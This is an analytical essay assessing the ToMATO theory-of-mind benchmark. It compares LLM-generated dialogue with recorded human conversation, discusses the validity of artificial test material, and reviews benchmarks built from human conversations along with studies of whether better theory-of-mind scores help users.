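ToMATO presents its dialogues as speech, so recorded speech is a more suitable comparison than typed chat. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) used transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which Americans discussed a set topic, usually with a stranger. They had four models generate calls matched to the real ones by topic and by the speakers' age, gender and education. They tried two prompts each with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second of which asked for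 words like "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh".

The table gives the average turn length in the main part of the call and the similarity in meaning between neighbouring turns, early in the discussion and slightly later. The last column shows how often readers thought an excerpt of about 400 words came from a conversation between people.

| Calls | Words per turn | Similarity, early | Similarity, later | Judged human |
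|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 64% |
| GPT-4, first prompt | 53 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 35% |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 56 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second prompt | 78 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 24% |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 18% |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 16% |

GPT-4 and Claude wrote turns several times as long as people's. Unlike real speakers, the speakers they simulated became more alike. With the first prompt, GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely". Utterances in ToMATO average 41.6 tokens, or roughly 30 words, which is shorter than GPT-4's turns but about twice as long as a turn in a human telephone conversation.

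The models also misused the small words people use to keep track of each other's minds. "Oh" usually signals that the speaker has learned or realised something, and "uh-huh" that a listener is following. People said "uh-huh" about once every 100 words, while most of the models hardly ever said it. When Mayor and colleagues asked for such words, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh". When "oh" is that frequent, readers can't use it to tell when a speaker's state of mind has changed. A test built on dialogue like this omits or distorts some of the evidence people use to understand each other.

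Nearly every generated call also included "how are you", compared with fewer than 30% of the real ones. Simulated strangers were effusive about how much they had enjoyed the call, and many arranged to talk again or meet.

Vicuna and Wayfarer, both built on Llama models, came closest to people in turn length and similarity. They wrote each call all at once, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote turn by turn, so either the model or the method could explain the difference. The preference for scripts in the 2024 SOTOPIA experiment suggests that the method matters. In CoCoEval, however, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 with the plain prompt scored even further above the human level of consistency when they wrote 30 turns at once. Writing everything at once may make the rhythm of dialogue more natural but its content tidier. ToMATO couldn't use this method without giving one model access to both characters' thoughts.

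Readers were least convinced by Vicuna and Wayfarer, even though their turn length and similarity measurements were the most human-like. These percentages are rough because each comes from only four or five conversations, but they suggest that readers notice things the measurements don't capture.

Combining all the generated calls gives a more reliable result. Readers judged 29% of the long generated excerpts to be human, compared with 64% of the real ones. With snippets of only four turns, the figures were 38% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Generated talk can apparently pass for human for a few lines but is easier to recognize over a page. A ToMATO conversation is roughly 500 words, about as long as the excerpts that readers could tell apart. However, Mayor and colleagues published these results in 2025, and newer models may do better, particularly if developers train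 them on more recorded speech.

### What filtering for coherence removes

The annotators' check for consistency and harmful content removed 47 of ToMATO's 800 conversations, but Shinoda and colleagues don't report how many were removed for each reason.

Some of these deletions must have improved the test, because no reader can sensibly work out what a seller is thinking if he forgets halfway through that he owns the chair. But people are inconsistent too, as the human average of 5.2 out of 10 in CoCoEval shows. An annotator who expects written dialogue to make sense may reject conversations in which two people misunderstand each other, which a test about misunderstanding needs.

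The filter removed only 47 of the 800 conversations, so it could have greatly changed how often a behaviour appeared only if that behaviour was already uncommon. Suppose that 80 of the 800 contained an open misunderstanding, including all 47 that were removed. The share would fall from 10% to 4.4% (33 of 753). If 400 had contained one, again including all 47, the share would fall only from 50% to 47%. The filter also can't explain the absence of behaviours that Llama never generated. CoCoEval's results suggest that Llama's tendency to generate tidy conversations is likely to matter more than the annotators' removal of untidy ones.

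The later check on individual questions probably removed more of the untidiness, because it kept only questions with a single accepted answer. In CoCoEval, the two most common of the ten behaviours among people were leaving their intention unclear and evading a question. When a character does either, several thoughts may fit the words equally well, so a question about that line is likely to fail the check. The line then stays in the transcript, but the test no longer includes a question about it.

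A sound puzzle needs an answer that readers can defend, but much of what people say in real life doesn't reveal a single defensible thought. A stricter check therefore makes the puzzles better but less representative of ordinary conversation, and this trade-off is hard to avoid. Reporting how the rejected conversations and questions differed from the accepted ones would at least show what the check had removed.

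### Do assigned personalities restore variety?

If generated speakers are too polite and too alike, giving them different personalities might help. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites work in which character descriptions widened the range of psychological traits in generated dialogue.

Bian and colleagues' experiment suggests that the benefit may be partial. Some of their characters had roles invented by a model, and others had short self-descriptions written by people. With the human-written descriptions, different characters' messages were less alike, but each character's own messages were often more alike. ToMATO's five adjectives might produce the same pattern. Its questions would then be harder for reasons unrelated to the reader's social reasoning, because the wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other turns, and a repetitive character's thoughts would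 be hard to tell apart.

Trait prompts might also produce exaggerated traits. Models that wrote one turn at a time produced far too many misunderstandings when prompted for a human amount, and far too many "oh"s when prompted to use the word. Similarly, Llama might make a disagreeable character object at every turn, though real disagreeable people object only some of the time. This is an inference from other models and instructions, not a finding about ToMATO, but it is consistent with the exaggerated traits that researchers have found in other role-play.

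The opposite error is also possible if Llama plays disagreeable characters too mildly and neurotic ones too strongly. Differences in scores between personalities would then partly reflect how Llama distorts each trait.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what is needed. Four models each generated 250 disputes between a buyer and a seller over matters such as a refund, an apology and a bad review. The prompts followed those of KODIS, an existing set of human disputes. Each speaker had a Big Five profile, with each trait set to one of three strengths in either direction, and the researchers drew the profiles to match the distribution among people. ToMATO offers only "agreeable" or "disagreeable", in the proportions found among SOTOPIA's characters.

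Every simulated speaker in that experiment had a personality profile, so comparing the disputes with human ones can't show what the profiles contributed. A direct test would run each of ToMATO's scenes with and without the personality adjectives, then count objections, evasions and visible misunderstandings in both versions and in recordings of people in similar situations. The adjectives would be restoring variety if they brought the counts closer to the human ones, but they would be replacing one unrealistic pattern with another if disagreeable characters objected several times as often as disagreeable people do.

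## Must the material be realistic, and what do human conversations add?

Generated conversations tend to be tidier and more polite than human ones, but a test can be useful even if its material is unlike ordinary life. In the Sally-Anne task, children watch one doll move another doll's marble, which few of them ever see elsewhere. Psychologists use the task to test an ability rather than to predict how children behave around marbles, and ToMATO might be useful in the same way.

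### The case for artificial material

The best-known defence of artificial experiments is Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. Mook argues that critics often fault experiments for lacking it when the experimenters never meant to generalise. An experiment may instead test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does.

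One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could choose between a wire "mother" that gave milk and a cloth one that didn't. No monkey in the wild faces that choice, but it tested the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because mothers feed them. If that were true, the monkeys should have preferred the wire mother, but they clung to the cloth one.

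On this view, ToMATO's conversations don't need to resemble real ones. If a model can infer what speakers feel, it should choose the right option whenever the text supports that option, even if no two people would have the conversation. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, similarly hold that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

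Making a test look more lifelike may not help much. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, argues that generalisation depends on what a setting means to the people in it rather than on its surface realism. ToMATO's characters have jobs and debts, which makes them more lifelike than dolls with marbles, but the task is still to read about other people and answer multiple-choice questions.

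### What failure and success each show

Realism matters more when testers draw conclusions about real use, as Shinoda and colleagues do. An old complaint about psychology experiments is that researchers sample people carefully but situations hardly at all, then generalise to both. ToMATO has a similar problem because its design did not ensure that the scenarios were representative of the conversations in which people use language models.

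Suppose that a share $e$ of the moments in a test involve speakers who are easy to read. If a model is right about a proportion $a_E$ of these moments and a proportion $a_H$ of the harder ones, its score is

$$S = e\,a_E + (1-e)\,a_H.$$

Suppose a model is right about 95% of easy moments ($a_E$) and 50% of hard ones ($a_H$). It would score 90.5% on a test where 90% of the moments are easy. If only 40% are easy in real conversations, it would be right 68% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the share of easy moments ($e$) is probably high in ToMATO, because its recorded thoughts should be easier to infer than real people's. A high score on characters who are easy to read therefore may not carry over to people.

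Failure on artificial conversations is more likely than success to generalise to human ones, because a model that can't follow characters who show their feelings plainly is unlikely to do better with people who hide them. This fits another of Mook's points, that an artificial setting sometimes strengthens a generalisation.

The failure counts, though, only if a careful reader could defend the recorded answer and the model erred by misreading the character. GPT-4o mini's score fell sharply after a change of prompt, for example, but probably because of the format of its answers. Even a failure that meets both conditions shows only that a weakness exists, not how often it would matter. In a live conversation, a model can ask what somebody meant, but ToMATO doesn't allow this.

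This asymmetry helps Shinoda and colleagues, because their conclusion is a warning. They can show that the models of 2024 misread characters whom most people understood, even if they can't show that the characters are realistic. Their warning about personality is harder to defend, because they don't report human scores for each trait to compare with the models' scores. A developer who advertised a high ToMATO score as proof that a model understands customers would need much more evidence.

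### Can models stand in for people?

Researchers disagree about whether models can replace human participants at all. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. They suggested that models could be useful for particular topics, tasks and stages of research, such as trying out an idea before running a study with people, but they did not propose replacing people altogether. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* similarly argues that researchers can solve the known faults of simulated participants, and that the method is already good enough for pilot studies.

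Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, are much more cautious. They accept that models can sound human, citing a version of the Turing test in which judges compared a person with a model and picked Llama-3.1 as the human in 56% of cases and GPT-4.5 in 73%. But they argue that believable dialogue isn't evidence that a model reaches its decisions as people do. A simulation that only reproduces familiar patterns may go wrong when conditions change. When many simulated people interact, small faults may also spread, for instance by drawing them all towards the same average personality and an artificial consensus.

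Taillandier and colleagues set different standards for different uses:

- Games and other interactive settings mainly need a plausible story, so models are well suited to them.
- Exploratory work is defensible if the patterns survive repeated runs, rewording of the prompts and a change of model, and if evidence could prove them wrong.
- Research into causes requires a model to work inside a larger simulation with explicit rules, which researchers then check at several levels.
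- Current methods don't support precise forecasts, such as election results.

Both sides allow exploratory use and differ mainly on how much a close match with human answers proves. A correlation of 0.95 with average ratings is impressive, but a model could achieve it while giving nearly the same answers no matter which person it was playing. Average ratings therefore show little about the differences between people, which ToMATO depends on.

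ToMATO needs only plausible scenes with defensible answers to work as a source of puzzles. But it has to meet the standard for research to count as evidence about how disagreeable or neurotic people talk. It doesn't yet meet even the standard for exploratory research, because Shinoda and colleagues generated all the conversations with one model. They would need to show that the same gaps between personalities appear when a different model plays the characters.

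### Tests made from human material

Several recent tests avoid the stand-in problem by taking their material from people. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) builds Common-ToM from recorded telephone conversations. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses counselling, emotional support and persuasion conversations. SUITE, by Zhenze Mo, Chance Jiajie Li and colleagues, uses Reddit comments. It appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CharToM-QA, which is a middle case because its characters are fictional but human novelists wrote them.

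| Test | Material | Who supplies the mental states | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-ToM | Four telephone conversations | Annotators label beliefs, and rules turn the labels into answers | 7,374 |
| DialToM | 2,450 dialogues between a helper or persuader and another person | GPT-4o drafts them, and paid workers check them | 41,601 before checking |
| SUITE | Comments by 38 Reddit users on moral dilemmas | The user gives a verdict, and two annotators label the reasons | 227 |
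| CharToM-QA | 20 classic novels | Readers' notes, which experts and GPT-4o turn into answers | 1,035 |

Common-ToM is the closest to ordinary talk, since it uses calls recorded by people who weren't studying theory of mind. In one call, speaker A asks whether speaker B is not smoking now, and B replies that B is smoking. Annotators marked what each speaker believed before and after the reply, and whether each thought they both now accepted it. A program used these labels to generate yes-or-no questions about beliefs up to the third order (what B believes that A believes that B believes).

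Guessing gives about 50% on these questions. GPT-4 scored 63.4%, GPT-3.5 57.0% and a small Mistral model 60.6%. These models are from 2023, and current ones may do much better. Two graduate students correctly answered 80% of a sample of 60 questions, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%. Soubki and colleagues built a system that predicts each speaker's beliefs and then applies rules to answer the questions. It scored 71.0%, but it had the advantage of using the same rules that produced the answer key.

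Real conversations contained few of the misunderstandings that theory-of-mind tests usually rely on. Soubki and colleagues kept only a tenth of the most common cases, in which both speakers were certain of something and had just agreed on it. Even so, only 54 of the 7,374 questions (0.7%) concern moments when the two speakers differed over what they had established between them. By comparison, about 30% of ToMATO's second-order questions are about false beliefs. The human figure comes from only four calls and covers only beliefs, but it suggests that test-makers would need a great deal of natural conversation to collect many misunderstandings.

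DialToM covers the five kinds of mental state in ToMATO and a sixth, trust. Its dialogues are between humans, but not all of them are spontaneous. In one source, researchers assigned one person to persuade another to donate to charity. The answer key comes from GPT-4o, which read an excerpt and wrote down what the speaker believed, wanted or felt. Nobody asked the speakers themselves, so the key is a model's guess about real people, whereas ToMATO's recorded thoughts at least came before the words they explain.

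That may help to explain the scores. On four-option questions about a dialogue, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% to 99% across dialogue types, and GPT-5 scored 93% to 95%. Three crowdworkers scored 24% to 32%, about what guessing would give. Yadav and colleagues attribute the workers' low scores to the effort of reading specialised dialogue and to lapses in concentration. But workers had to score at least 80% on a version of this task to qualify, so carelessness or a fault in the procedure seems more likely than inability. In either case, the gap isn't evidence that models understand people better than humans do.

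In DialToM's second task, the model sees a description of somebody's mental state, without the dialogue, and has to choose how the conversation continues. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% to 87%, but GPT-5 scored only 15% to 17%. Most of the 14 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options must have attracted them. When Yadav and colleagues replaced these options with excerpts from unrelated dialogues, the other 13 models scored between 50% and 95%. A professional counsellor got all 20 sample questions right, and an expert co-author got 16, so the task is possible, at least for specialists. The difficulty of a test therefore depends heavily on its wrong options, not just on whether it uses human dialogue.

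### Knowing the person

SUITE and CharToM-QA test whether knowing more about a person helps a reader understand them, which ToMATO does not test. In SUITE, a model reads a Reddit user's past comments and a new moral dilemma. It then predicts whether the user would blame the person who posted it, which facts the user would cite, and which principle would justify the verdict. The verdicts are the users' own, although they are public judgements rather than thoughts in a two-way conversation.

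Mo and colleagues gave each model the user's own history, no history, or a different user's history. The last condition is the most useful because it shows whether a model uses information about that particular user or just examples of how Reddit users argue.

| Model | User's own history | No history | Another user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.1% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
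| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 40.1% | 53.7% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that a person's history helps models reason about that person, but the evidence is weak. The Qwen models scored 3.1 and 4.3 points higher with the right history than with the wrong one, which could be chance with only 227 questions, and the right history made no difference for Llama. Llama's results may also contain an error, since its score on each of the three kinds of question is the same with either history but its overall scores differ.

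CharToM-QA gives clearer evidence that background matters, at least to human readers. It draws on notes about characters' beliefs, intentions, emotions or desires that users of reading apps had attached to passages in novels. Eight people who had doctorates or were studying for them answered 150 four-option questions. Each question went to one person who had read the novel and one who hadn't, and both saw a short passage first and then a longer one.

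| Reader | Short passage | Longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| People who hadn't | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Knowing the novel raised scores by 13 to 18 points. The longer passage helped people but not the models, even though these famous books were probably in the models' training data. The models are now old, so this result may no longer hold. ToMATO's readers get only one conversation, so they are always in the position of someone who hasn't read the book. The test therefore measures how well a model understands strangers, which is only part of understanding people.

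Even people who knew the novel disagreed with the answer key on 38% of the questions. Some of these disagreements were probably mistakes, but the key also records one reader's interpretation. Two annotators checked 100 of the notes for Zhou and colleagues and judged 80% accurate, 13% open to interpretation and 7% inappropriate.

### Real words, inferred minds

Human conversations consist of things people actually said, but the correct answers to questions about them are less certain. ToMATO's answer key has some authority because Llama invented the characters along with their thoughts. In Common-ToM and DialToM, an outsider or a model has inferred what a real speaker had in mind, and the speaker might disagree. Outsiders also sometimes disagree with each other. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that, on 26% of the items in a sample of benchmarks, fewer than half of people agreed with the answer.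 A test-maker could avoid this problem by asking the speakers what they were thinking, as researchers on empathic accuracy do.

Human conversations also give researchers less control over personality. A researcher can run the same generated scene twice and change only one trait, which is impossible with two real people. Real people's traits may be correlated with their age, job or education. Those traits also show only faintly in their choice of words, so any effect of personality on scores will probably be small.

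Human conversations have the advantage of showing a trait in many different people. The charity dialogues in DialToM come from PersuasionForGood, whose 1,017 conversations include the participants' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Splitting the conversations at the median neuroticism score of the people asked to donate would put roughly 500 in each group. Individual oddities would largely average out across hundreds of people, but not across ToMATO's few neurotic characters.

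Such a comparison would still need a better answer key than GPT-4o's guesses, because those guesses may be more accurate for some personalities than for others. One partial solution is to ask about something the conversation later reveals, such as whether the person agreed to donate. The answer wouldn't depend on anyone's interpretation, though the question would be about the person's behavior rather than their thoughts.

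### Do models rank the same way on both kinds of test?

ToMATO's artificial material would matter less to anyone choosing between models if the best models on ToMATO were also the best on human conversations. The published scores allow a rough check of this for three small models. The CharToM-QA figures are averages over its English multiple-choice results, and the model versions may differ between tests.

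| Test | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 60.9% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Common-ToM | 60.6% | 57.0% | not tested |
| CharToM-QA | 39.9% | 45.5% | 40.9% |

Mistral scores higher than GPT-3.5 on ToMATO and the telephone calls but lower on the novels. Three models are far too few to show how well the rankings generally agree. GPT-3.5 may do better on the novels only because it learned more about them in training, and small models' scores can change by many points when the prompt changes.

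A proper comparison would give dozens of models both kinds of test, with the same instructions and number of answer options. It would also need an ordinary reading test as a control. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the two tests could rank models similarly just because both reflect model size.

### Do better scores help the people who use models?

Even when a test is made from human conversations, the model only observes them. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether methods that raise theory-of-mind scores also make a model better to interact with, which bears on the tests' predictive validity.

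Gong and colleagues took four methods from earlier research. One prompts the model to consider how a situation may develop and reflect on it before replying, and another prompts it to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model on theory-of-mind problems, which they rewrote in the first person. They applied all four methods to Llama-3.1-8B, and both prompting methods and one of the training methods to GPT-4o. The methods improved both models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

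The benefits were much less consistent in simulated conversations with users. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. In one set of conversations about mental health, each prompting method raised GPT-4o's average rating for qualities such as listening and empathy from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama gained less, and training lowered its ratings for ethics, from 5.85 to 5.50 with the method based on trial and reward.

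Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss a problem of their own, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work, for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked replies from the original model and the modified versions without knowing which was which. Among the GPT-4o versions, the two prompted ones ranked first 29.1% and 26.5% of the time, and the original 21.9%. The overall differences in ranking were not significant for either family of models ($p = 0.52$ for GPT-4o and $p = 0.94$ for Llama).

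Only about 50 people judged each family, so the study could have missed a small preference. But the results are evidence against the assumption that users will notice every gain on a theory-of-mind test.

The fault may lie more with the methods than with the tests. Training can teach a model the habits of a test without improving the underlying ability, as probably happened with Llama-3-8B on ToMATO. A test can therefore be a poor measure of models trained for it and still be a reasonable measure of others. Gong and colleagues compared versions of the same two models, so their study doesn't show whether, among many different models, the higher-scoring ones are better to talk to.

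A similar study could test the claim about personality. On ToMATO's second-order questions, the gap between stable and neurotic characters was much larger for GPT-4o mini than for Mistral 7B. If these gaps reflect how the models would treat people, neurotic users should be less satisfied than stable users with GPT-4o mini, and the difference should be smaller with Mistral. Researchers could give several hundred users a Big Five questionnaire, assign each at random to one of the models, and ask afterwards how well it had understood them.
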